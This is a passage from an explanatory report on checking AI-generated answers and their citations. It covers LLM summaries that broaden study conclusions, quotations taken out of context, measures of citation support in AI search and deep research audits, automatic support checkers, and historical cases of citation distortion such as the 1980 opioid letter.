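One of their measures subtracts the share of originals with such a broad conclusion from the share of summaries with one. In a set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, a difference of 45 percentage points. Across the prompts the researchers tried, the difference was 45–60 points for ChatGPT-4o, 69–73 for Llama 3.3 70B and 26–67 for DeepSeek. Claude models did best, with differences between −1 and 20.

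Asking for accuracy did not help. When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65 to 80. For GPT-4 Turbo, it rose from 50 to 56. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, seemed to work better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. However, people who use a chatbot through its ordinary interface usually can't change this setting.

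The researchers also looked at summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. These were not significantly broader than the original articles, so a summary can keep a study's limits. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles.

Peters and Chin-Yee took the original text as the standard and did not judge whether a broader conclusion was justified, so some of the shifts they counted are harmless. If a trial was large and well designed, "the drug reduces pain" may be a fair way to report that it reduced pain in the participants. The figures therefore show how often conclusions lost their limits, which does not always make them false. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. But the pattern was uneven (ChatGPT-4.5 widened conclusions far less than ChatGPT-4o),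 and they ran their last tests in March 2025, so the trend may not hold for current models.

### Whether the full quotation undoes the impression

Some evidence suggests that people don't completely change their minds after seeing the full text, so a quotation taken out of context may still influence an evaluator who later reads the original.

Matthew McGlone, a communication researcher, studied quoting out of context, which he called "contextomy". In a well-known case, advertising for the 1995 film *Se7en* quoted a critic as calling it "a small masterpiece", when the critic was describing the opening credits. In *Contextomy* (2005), McGlone concluded that a quotation cut in this way gives readers a false idea of what its author meant, and can also distort how they interpret the same words when they later see them in context.

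Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues note that false information often continues to affect how people reason about events after it is retracted, but that the evidence is mixed on whether it continues to affect their impressions of a person. A quotation taken out of context may be harder to correct than an outright falsehood because its words are genuine. Readers who learn that the context was missing have to reinterpret the words, rather than discard them as they could a made-up statement.

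These findings come from people reading about public figures and events, and a trained rater who expects to be misled may behave differently. Still, they suggest an easy precaution, which is to show evaluators the surrounding text when they first see a quotation, before they form a view, instead of putting it behind a link for those who have doubts.

### Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone

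One remedy is to add the missing information to the sentence itself. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) called this "decontextualization" in a paper of that name. The term is confusing here because a decontextualized quotation is one that has lost its context, so "stand-alone rewriting" is a clearer name.

Their definition has two parts. Take a sentence *s* that appears in a context *c*. A rewritten sentence *s′* is valid if a reader can understand it with no context at all, and if it is then true in exactly the circumstances in which *s* was true in its original place:

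meaning(s′, no context) = meaning(s, c)

"Decontextualization: Making Sentences Stand-Alone" (Choi et al., 2021) describes training models on Wikipedia sentences that people had rewritten to make sense on their own while keeping their original meaning. The edits are typically small, such as replacing a pronoun with a name, completing a partial name, adding a missing place or time, or deleting a linking word such as "however". For example, "Flooding closed it the following year" might become "Flooding closed the Marsh Lane library in 2008" (both sentences are invented). Annotators could also mark a sentence as impossible to repair, for instance if it depended on too much of the preceding text.

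This works well for pronouns and relative dates, but the new sentence is no longer a quotation and will fail a verbatim check. Journalists solve this by keeping the original words and putting additions in brackets, as in "Flooding closed it (the Marsh Lane library) the following year (2008)". Software can then check the words outside the brackets against the source, and the evaluator can see which parts the system supplied.

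The additions can be wrong, which is a reason to make few of them. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) propose that a rewritten claim should contain enough to stand alone but add as little as possible beyond that.

The most misleading quotations often don't look incomplete. The invented quotation about ginger tea and blood pressure has no pronoun to resolve, so a model trained to fill gaps may find nothing to fix. Choi and colleagues' definition doesn't require a rewrite to add that the hot water group improved just as much, because the sentence about the tea drinkers is true with or without that fact. But without it, readers can't see why they shouldn't draw a conclusion from the sentence.

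### Retrieving more of the document

Developers can instead give the model more text. A common design searches small chunks, because they are easier to match to a question, then gives the writing model each matching chunk with its neighbours. In the invented ginger tea report, this would include the hot water result in the model's input.

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) describes a variation in which a language model reads the whole document before it is indexed and writes a short note for each chunk, explaining where the chunk fits. A chunk that begins "The company's revenue grew by 3%" would get a note with the name of the company and the quarter. In Anthropic's own tests, the share of relevant chunks missing from the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 3.7%, and to 2.9% when the system also ran a keyword search over the chunks and their notes. The method requires an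 extra pass through every document and makes the index longer.

Those figures measure whether the system finds the right chunk, not whether the model then represents it accurately. It probably won't always do so, since many of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested were given the whole abstract and still left out the limits it stated. Retrieving more context is necessary when a chunk boundary cut off the qualifications, but it doesn't stop a model from omitting qualifications it was given.

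### Showing the evaluator the neighbouring text

The evaluator can catch both kinds of loss if the interface shows enough of the page. At the moment, this mostly depends on people following links. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Many respondents never use chatbots for news, so the figure for actual users is probably higher. Even so, far more people will see the original paragraph if the interface puts it next to the quotation than if they have to follow a link.

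The main drawback of reading quotations in context is the time it takes. At 240 words a minute, a 25-word quotation takes about six seconds to read. The paragraph it came from, together with the paragraphs before and after, might come to 300 words and take 75 seconds. For an answer with 20 citations, reading the quotations in context would take roughly 25 minutes, compared with two minutes for the quotations alone. These estimates don't include time to think, and thorough checking takes much longer. Journalists in the EBU study said that working through a single response could take several hours.

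Reading the neighbouring paragraphs may not be enough. The date of an article is usually at the top of the page, a speaker's name may appear only once near the beginning, and the fact that a programme is satirical may be clear only from its title or reputation. An interface can easily print the date, the speaker and the type of publication next to every quotation. The label "BBC News, 2006" would have been enough to expose the problem with Copilot's vaccine trial.

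A fixed window of text around a quotation will not reliably include qualifications that appear deep in the document. A paper may define "recovery" in its methods section in a way that patients would not recognize, or report on its last page that half the participants dropped out. Few evaluators will read the whole paper, but a model can read it for them and point to any sentence that would change how they understand the quotation. Hirsch and colleagues' model judge did much the same for extracted snippets, although it gave a verdict instead of a passage to read.

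An example with invented numbers shows how this could save time. Suppose 5% of quotations have lost important context, and the model flags 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would then flag 13.5% of all quotations, and about three in ten flags would be justified. In an answer with 20 citations, the evaluator would read the extra text for two or three of them, which takes three or four minutes instead of 25. The evaluator would also miss one in five of the quotations that have lost important context, without knowing which. That is more acceptable when someone is using the answer to settle a bet than when a doctor is using it to choose a dose.

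Sometimes the missing context is also absent from the cited document. In its answer about Musk's alleged salute, Gemini relied on a Wikipedia page for a claim about his appeal to extremist groups. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. An evaluator who read the whole page would still not have learned who had made the claim or on what grounds.

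## Checking that the passage supports the claim as worded

Once an evaluator knows what a passage means in context, they can compare it with the claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) distinguish three degrees of support in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. A citation gives full support if the page backs everything in the statement, partial support if it backs some of it but omits or contradicts the rest, and no support if it backs none of it.

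An evaluator can test for full support by putting "According to this page" in front of the statement and asking whether an ordinary reader of the page would agree. "According to this page, magnesium improves sleep" fails if the page reports only that older adults in one trial fell asleep sooner. The test doesn't establish whether magnesium improves sleep.

### Common gaps between passage and claim

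Suppose a survey finds that people who take magnesium sleep better than people who don't. An answer that cites the survey for "magnesium improves sleep" has turned a correlation into a cause. People who take supplements may also drink less coffee or go to bed earlier, and a simple comparison can't rule out that these habits explain the difference. The evaluator can often spot the change in the verb, for instance when the source has "is linked to" and the answer has "reduces" or "boosts".

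Answers also change "may" to "does". A quotation taken out of context hides the hedge from the evaluator, but here the passage still includes it, so the evaluator can catch the change by comparing the answer's sentence with the passage's word by word.

Another common mistake is to apply a finding to cases the source didn't cover. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes an overview that listed 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Academy Awards. One cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the show's usual length. The time was a reasonable guess, but neither page reported a schedule for 2026.

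Sometimes the cited page is only about a related topic. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an AI search engine stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system. The NASA page it cited reported that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet's existence for the first time, which isn't the same as photographing one. An evaluator who skims the page for matching words would probably accept the citation, because the page mentions the telescope, an exoplanet and a "first".

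An answer can also combine two sources to support a conclusion that neither states. Suppose one page states that many older adults get too little magnesium, and another states that people who get too little magnesium often sleep badly. An answer might cite both for the claim that many older adults sleep badly because they lack magnesium. But the second page reports only a correlation, and the older adults who lack magnesium may not be the ones who sleep badly.

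Combining sources is fine when the conclusion needs no extra assumption. Liu and colleagues imagine one page stating that cycling improves cardiovascular health and another stating that it lowers cholesterol. Together, the pages fully support a sentence that lists both benefits.

### Citation recall and citation precision

To score a whole answer, Liu and colleagues use two measures:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need a citation

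citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

In their scheme, every statement about the outside world needs a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic". A citation that gives only partial support counts towards precision if the statement's citations fully support it together and none does so alone.

This invented answer has five statements and six citations:

| Statement | What the cited pages support | Full support? | Citations that count |
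|---|---|---|---|
| The body needs magnesium | Page A: all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Nuts and spinach contain magnesium | Page B: nuts. Page C: spinach | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| One trial in older adults found no clear effect on sleep | Page D: all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Magnesium supplements are safe for adults and children | Page E: adults only | No | 0 of 1 |
| Magnesium cures insomnia | Page F: none of it (it describes insomnia) | No | 0 of 1 |

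Three of the five statements have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so citation precision is 67%.

Evaluators need to read the two measures together. A system that cited every page on the web for every statement would have high recall but very low precision. In the magnesium answer, deleting the citation to page F would raise precision to 80% but leave in the claim about curing insomnia. Adding five trivial statements, each with a good citation, would raise recall to 80%. Both measures count every statement or citation equally, so the dangerous claim affects the scores no more than the one about spinach.

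### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines in early 2023. They paid 34 people to rate the answers.

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
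| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, citations fully supported only about half of the statements, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the statement they were attached to. Systems that seemed more useful tended to cite less well. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.53 with citation recall (the share of statements that are fully supported) and −0.96 with citation precision (the share of citations that support their statement).

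These correlations are calculated from the averages of just four systems, so one system can change them a lot. YouChat seemed the most useful but rarely backed up its statements. Without YouChat, the correlation with recall goes from −0.53 to about +0.96, while the correlation with precision stays strongly negative at about −0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of a trade-off with precision than with recall, though both results rest on very few systems.

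Raters judged usefulness from the text of the answer before they saw any citations, so they weren't penalizing the systems for citing sources. Liu and colleagues think copying explains the trade-off between usefulness and citation support. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its statements easy to support but not always relevant. Asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it repeated statements about biological evolution from two web pages. YouChat answered the question fluently but cited nothing. Liu and colleagues believe a system could be both useful and well cited.

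### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending Google searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They divided the overviews into 98,020 single-fact claims, then had a language model compare every claim with the pages its overview cited. The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims.

Most of these failures were omissions. No cited page mentioned the fact in 7.0% of all claims. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the sources conflicted with each other, for example by giving different release years for the same film.

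The true rate could be lower than 11%. The researchers did not read social media or video pages, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Some pages, especially weather forecasts, had also changed by the time the researchers saved them, which left the "Climate" category with a support rate of 48%.

Other, more lenient choices lower the failure rate. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if that page wasn't the one attached to the sentence. Claims with only vague support also passed, including the one about when the Academy Awards would end. Counting these as failures would raise the rate from 11.0% to 15.4%.

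Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in overviews for health searches, while Agnoli and colleagues' corrected estimate for health questions was only 56.7%. The higher figure comes from just 74 overviews of trending searches, not from a medical benchmark. The two teams used different software to judge support, which may account for part of the gap.

In a third test, done for the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of searches in which the overview and its sources didn't match also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to TechSpot. So the overviews seem to have become more accurate while their citations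 became less useful for checking them.

According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another on an old benchmark full of errors. Wrong answers in the benchmark would distort the accuracy figures, but they matter less when judging whether a page supports an overview. The objection to AI grading applies to both results and to most of the other audits in this section.

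Oumi's finding of a mismatch in 56% of searches may be consistent with the 11% rate of unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found. The overviews in Xu and colleagues' study had about 13 claims each, and 58% of the overviews they could check had at least one unsupported claim. If Oumi counted an overview as mismatched when any part of it lacked support, the two studies found nearly the same rate.

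### Deep research reports

A single deep research report can cite more than a hundred pages, too many for most people to check by hand. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al., 2026) automates this check for 100 research tasks. Its software checks whether each cited page supports its claim and computes two figures. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that pass, averaged over the tasks, and effective citations are the number that pass per task.

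These figures can rank systems differently. According to Paper Notes' summary of *DeepResearch Bench*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had a citation accuracy of 78.3% and 165 effective citations per task, while Perplexity Deep Research had an accuracy of 82.6% and 31 effective citations. Gemini gave readers five times as many good citations, but also roughly 45 bad ones per report, compared with about seven for Perplexity. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) points out that the number of effective citations depends on the length of the report, so the two should be published together.

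*DRACO* (2026) grades reports against a separate list of criteria for each task. Citation quality is one of four dimensions, so a report's score doesn't show what share of its claims have support. A team at Perplexity built the benchmark with a professor at Harvard Business School, using requests that people had sent to Perplexity's deep research product. That product came first in every subject and every category of criteria. The ranking may be correct, but it would be more convincing if an independent group reproduced it with tasks from another source.

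More searching doesn't necessarily lead to better support. When Onweller, Lumer and colleagues raised the maximum number of times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cited pages were still relevant at least 92% of the time. The researchers think the models had trouble keeping facts from many sources apart. Some of the decline may come from how the researchers' software handles uncited sentences, if reports based on more searching contain more of them.

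### Finding the component that made the error

Developers can't tell from a low score what to fix. Hirsch and colleagues measured a citation recall of 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for a third open-source system, TrajectoryKit. To find where each error first appeared, they compared the failed sentence with the material that the last component had received. If that material supported the sentence and had the right citations, they repeated the test on the component before it, and so on back through the system.

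They sorted the errors into four types:

- **Hallucination:** the component's input doesn't support the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the input supports the sentence but has no source for it.
- **Uncited output:** the component had a source but left out the citation.
- **Insufficient citations:** the component kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

The three systems failed for different reasons. In MS-Agent, only about 11% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations. Many of the rest were faulty citations, and some reports cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and it often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Yet TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on DeepResearch Bench's measure of report quality, so a developer who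 looked only at that score would have missed the difference.

Most of AI-Q's errors came from the orchestrator, the component that writes the final report, so Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to it. One replaced the notes it worked from with excerpts from the cited pages. The other added an instruction not to use information without citations. Either change raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% without a noticeable loss of quality. However, each of these figures has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so the gain could partly be due to chance.

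### Why the figures can't be compared

*DREAM* (2026) reviews benchmarks for deep research and notes that they differ substantially in terminology, scope and implementation. Such differences can greatly change the score of the invented magnesium answer, which has a citation recall of 60% and a citation precision of 67%. If the evaluator splits the statements about nuts and spinach and about adults and children into single facts, five of seven facts are supported, or 71%. If a citation passes with any degree of support, five of the six citations pass, or 83%. If only full support counts, two pass, or 33%. If the whole answer has to be free of unsupported claims, it scores zero.

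Published audits make these choices differently:

| Audit | Unit it counts | Pages that can support the unit | Judge | Share with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentence | Those cited in the sentence | People | 51.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Single fact | Any page the overview cites | Model | 89.0% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentence that needs a citation | Those a model matches to the sentence | Model | 7.1–58.7% |
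| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence paired with one citation | That page alone | Model | 39–77% (frontier models) |

The table therefore doesn't show that AI Overviews are better supported than deep research reports, or that support has improved since 2023. The systems, questions and dates also differ. *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* reports that 97.5% of statements from one deep research configuration were unsupported in an audit called DeepTRACE, so the extremes are even further apart than the table shows. Comparisons within a single audit are much safer, because every system has to meet the same standard.

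### How automatic support checkers work

Older support checkers are usually entailment models. These learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled, then estimate how likely the first text is to imply the second, contradict it or do neither. They are fast, but many can process only short texts, so developers must split a long page into pieces and test each one separately. This can miss support that is spread over several pieces.

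Newer checkers give the claim and the source text to a general language model. Xu and colleagues first had a model split each overview into claims and replace pronouns with names, so that every claim made sense on its own. They then gave the model the claims, the full text of the cited pages and several worked examples. It had to assign each claim one of five labels and give the evidence for its choice.

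Hirsch and colleagues added a safeguard in which their model first copies out every excerpt that might support a sentence, and software confirms that the excerpts occur in the input. The model then judges whether the excerpts are enough to support the sentence.

How well do these checkers agree with people? In Xu and colleagues' study, the model's label matched the human label for 98 of 100 claims. For Hirsch and colleagues' model, the match was only 76%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which researchers allow for with Cohen's kappa:

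κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model's kappa with the final human labels was 0.62, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two people labelling the same sentences independently had a kappa of 0.71, so some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. Annotators had to choose between six labels, including several for missing or incomplete citations.

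The 98% figure is probably too optimistic for other settings. The annotators worked from the same references the model had matched to each claim, so they may have missed evidence that it had overlooked elsewhere. The sample also had only 20 claims per label. The annotators agreed with all 20 of the model's "omitted" verdicts, but a checker that got 14% of such verdicts wrong would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

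Smaller, specialized models seem to be less reliable. Onweller and colleagues cite *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for this task scored about 80%, averaged over supported and unsupported claims. Newer models may do better.

### Where the checkers fail

Checkers can be too lenient or too strict. Both of the errors in Xu and colleagues' sample overstated the support, whereas the classifier that Agnoli and colleagues used was stricter than people. If researchers know the error rates, they can correct the overall figure. Let *m* be the share of claims the checker passes, *s* the share of supported claims it passes and *f* the share of unsupported claims it wrongly passes. Then

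true share with support = (m − f) / (s − f)

If *m* is 50%, *s* is 80% and *f* is 10% (invented values), the true share is 57%. The correction fixes the average but can't identify which verdicts were wrong, so it is little help to someone checking a single answer.

Some errors occur before the checker compares a claim with the passage. Xu and colleagues used a model to extract claims from a sample of 100 overviews. It extracted 1,379 claims, nearly all correctly, but missed 273 facts. Nobody checked those facts, so they didn't affect the overviews' results. The checker also can't assess pages that block automated visitors or that have changed since the system read them.

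A language model used as a checker may also pass a true claim it learned in training even if the page doesn't mention it, just as a person might pass a claim they already know is true. Models can also rate their own writing or longer text too highly, and the mere presence of citations can bias their judgements when they compare whole answers.

Reasonable people often disagree about how much a reader may infer from a passage. If a page says a shop opens at nine every weekday, almost everyone would accept it as support for the claim that the shop opens at nine on Tuesday, but fewer would if that Tuesday were a public holiday. Onweller and colleagues cite *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), which compared checkers on 14 benchmarks and found that ambiguous labels substantially affected their ranking. A developer who picks the checker with the highest published score may therefore be picking the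 one that best matches the judgments of a particular group of annotators.

When an evaluator has a single answer to judge, the evidence a checker finds is often more useful than its verdict. Liu and colleagues asked their raters to copy out the sentences that supported each statement. They could do so for 99.5% of the statements that had at least partial support, and the exceptions included statements supported by an image. So if a checker passes a claim but can't point to a supporting sentence on the page, the evaluator has good reason to doubt the verdict. If it does point to one, the evaluator can read that sentence in context and apply the "According to this page" test themselves.

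## Tracing a citation back to the original work

A cited page can support a claim word for word and still only repeat what another page reported. To find out what the evidence is, the evaluator has to follow the citations back to the work that produced it, which might be a trial, an interview or a set of measurements. Medical researchers were auditing citations this way long before AI systems began citing sources, and they found real papers cited for claims those papers never established.

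### A belief built from 675 citations

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the claim that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is a protein best known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles had presented the claim as likely or established.

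Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the PubMed database and found 766 papers that might discuss the protein or its precursors in muscle disease. Of these, 242 discussed the molecules in this particular disease. He copied every statement about the claim with its references, then classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data. Greenberg then built a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow to the paper it cites. It had 636 supportive citations, 18 neutral ones and 21 critical ones.

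Citation bias, one of three kinds of distortion he named, is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Four papers with experimental data supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it, but the four received 94% of the 214 citations to this data. The neglected results included those of three independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Nobody published a rebuttal of these results, but later authors left them out.

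Amplification means adding support for a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive citation paths (chains of one or more citations linking papers) grew 777-fold to 220,553. If one review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review, those 14 citations create 54 paths, but there are still only four experiments. In the network, 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by a single research group.

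Invention is the creation of facts through citation. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations given for this claim, nine led to papers that didn't address timing. In a related case, three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 citation paths.

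Greenberg showed that belief in the claim had grown stronger than the evidence justified, but he did no experiments to test whether the claim is true. He studied only one claim, so his percentages may not be typical. He also had to interpret what each author meant, and other readers might sometimes disagree with him.

Citation bias can be unintentional. In the lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher who studies children's language problems recalls routinely citing three twin studies that agreed with each other. For a year or two, she forgot to mention a fourth that disagreed with them, even though she had collaborated with its authors.

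The network also shows the main limit of tracing, which is that it tests only the evidence an answer cites. An evaluator who carefully followed the references in one of the popular reviews would usually have arrived at the four supportive papers. Finding neglected evidence takes a separate search.

### The five-sentence letter about addiction

In January 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had gone through the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic, and found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals.

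Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 publications that had cited the letter by March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each one portrayed it. Of the 608, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) didn't mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital, so at least 322 did both. For comparison, eleven other letters that the journal printed around the same time had a median of 11 citations.

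The first of those figures isn't a count of errors, because Porter and Jick did conclude that addiction was rare. The trouble starts when a writer drops the hospital and applies the finding to people who take opioids at home for months. CBS News quoted sentences from two of the citing papers, which show how far the claim had moved:

| What to compare | The 1980 letter | The later papers |
|---|---|---|
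| Patients | Hospital patients with no history of addiction | A "pain population with no abuse history"; people with "painful conditions" |
| Treatment | At least one narcotic, with no details of dose or duration | No limit given |
| Kind of evidence | One count from existing files | "studies" |
| Result | Four cases among 11,882 patients who received narcotics | "literally at no risk"; addiction "rarely evolves" |

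The letter never mentions pain or what happened to patients after they went home, and Jick later confirmed that the study had not followed them after discharge. Even so, the review article *The opioid epidemic*, which describes how much the letter changed attitudes, says the four patients had well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital".

Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about prescribing. That is plausible, but citation counts can't separate the letter's effect from that of marketing. Citations rose markedly after the opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995, and its manufacturer trained sales representatives to cite the letter. In 2007, the company and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading doctors, regulators and patients about the risk of addiction.

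An evaluator could have caught the misuse by reading the letter's five sentences. For most of this period they would have needed a printed copy of the journal, because the full archive didn't go online until 2010, and many of the people who cited the letter had probably never seen it.

### Darwin on the eye

Charles Darwin is a famous victim of quote mining, in which people deliberately cut a quotation to suit their view. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he wrote that the idea of natural selection forming the eye "seems, I freely confess, absurd in the highest possible degree". Opponents of evolution have often quoted this as an admission that his theory fails.

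Darwin raised this objection in order to answer it. In the next sentence, he argued that the difficulty "can hardly be considered real" if there are many gradations between a simple eye and a complex one, each useful to its owner; if eyes vary and offspring inherit the variations; and if some of those variations are useful when conditions change. He then described simpler eyes in living animals.

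Anyone reading the book will see the reply, since it directly follows the confession. But suppose a retrieval system finds a web page that quotes only the first sentence, and cites that page for the claim that Darwin considered the evolution of the eye absurd. The quotation is on the page and the surrounding text seems to agree with the claim, so the evaluator can discover the problem only by looking up Darwin's own text.

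The missing sentence changes the meaning whether or not the writer cut it deliberately, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the motive. The motive might still affect how much they trust the writer's other quotations.

### Error rates in medical journals

In research on how often papers misrepresent their sources, a "quotation" is any statement that an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. A major error seriously misrepresents the source. For instance, the sources cited for one claim that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome never mention the condition. A minor error is an inaccuracy that doesn't fundamentally change the source's meaning, such as writing "42 patients" when the original described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

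*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and estimated that 11.9% of references had major errors, 11.5% had minor errors and 25.4% had an error of some kind. An update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated rates of 8.0% for major errors, 7.8% for minor errors and 16.9% overall.

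The rate fell because the method changed, not because authors had become more careful. Papers often cite the same reference more than once, on average 1.56 times in the studies that reported this. An article with 100 references, 156 quotations and 25 errors therefore has an error rate of 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. The update estimated the number of quotations wherever a study had reported only references. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the original 28 studies in the same way, the error rate was 17.0%, almost exactly the new figure. They found no improvement since the 1980s. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, had made the same correction and estimated a rate of 14.5%.

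Individual studies varied widely around these averages, with total error rates from 6.7% to 83.0% in the 2015 review. Raters also agree less about minor errors. The only study in that review to report separate figures found a kappa of just 0.26 for them, so the rate for major errors is probably more reliable. Baethge and Jergas cite an earlier analysis in which most wrong quotations mattered to the paper's message, with 21% of high importance and 74% of intermediate importance.

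*Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* describes quotation errors as difficult for people to detect, whereas Baethge and Jergas found that checking for them is often straightforward. Both can be true because readers who see only the citing sentence have little reason to suspect an error, but the mismatch is usually clear once they open the source.

Many authors seem to skip that step. According to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes software for checking scientific manuscripts, a 2003 analysis of misprints estimated that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other reference lists without reading the original. The estimate assumes that when many papers repeat the same typing error in a reference, their authors probably copied it from each other. This evidence is indirect, because a person can copy a reference and still read the paper.

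### How to trace a citation

An evaluator can adapt the methods of these audits to an AI answer:

1. Open the cited work and check whether it contains the evidence or takes it from somewhere else. In the latter case, follow its references to the work that produced the evidence.
2. Find the passage there. If the work has nothing on the subject, the citation is what Greenberg calls a dead end.
3. Compare the scope of the passage with that of the claim, including the people, the setting, the treatment and how certain the original authors were.
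4. Do the same for the answer's other citations, and group together those that lead to the same work.

Suppose an answer cites a news story, a hospital page, a blog and a review article for the claim that magnesium improves sleep. The first three all describe the same trial in older adults, and the review covers that trial and one other. The four citations therefore lead back to only two trials, and the one in older adults doesn't justify a claim about everyone.

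The first step can be hard because writers sometimes leave out the intermediate source. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* studies cases in which authors learn about an original work from a second paper but cite only the original. The reference list then makes it look as if they read the original, but their sentence may repeat the second paper's mistakes. A reader can still find such a mistake by comparing the sentence with the original, but the comparison won't show where the mistake came from.

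*Micropublications* proposes making tracing easier by publishing claims in a format that software can follow back to the data and methods behind them. Until papers and web pages do this routinely, somebody has to read the documents to trace a claim.

### Several citations with one root

Copies matter because they make a claim look better confirmed than it is. If *k* sources are independent and each report is *r* times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, then

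odds after reading = odds before × rᵏ

Suppose an evaluator thinks a claim is 50% likely, and each independent report multiplies the odds that it is true by *r* = 3 (an invented value). Three independent reports raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If the second and third reports only copy the first, the odds should rise to just 3 to 1, or 75%.

Real sources often fall between these extremes. A second analysis of the same trial can add useful detail, but any flaw in how the researchers ran the trial affects both analyses. Even separate experiments can share a weakness. All four supportive papers in Greenberg's network came from one laboratory, and their chemical tests could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from its precursor. Two of the papers probably reported mostly the same data.

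Language models can recognize that two papers report the same trial and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 an initial report from a clinical trial, followed by either a later paper on the same trial or a report from a different one. One case tested the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. When they asked the model directly which paper came from an independent trial, it answered correctly in all ten attempts. When they asked it in a separate session to weigh the evidence, it marked the later paper on the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment.

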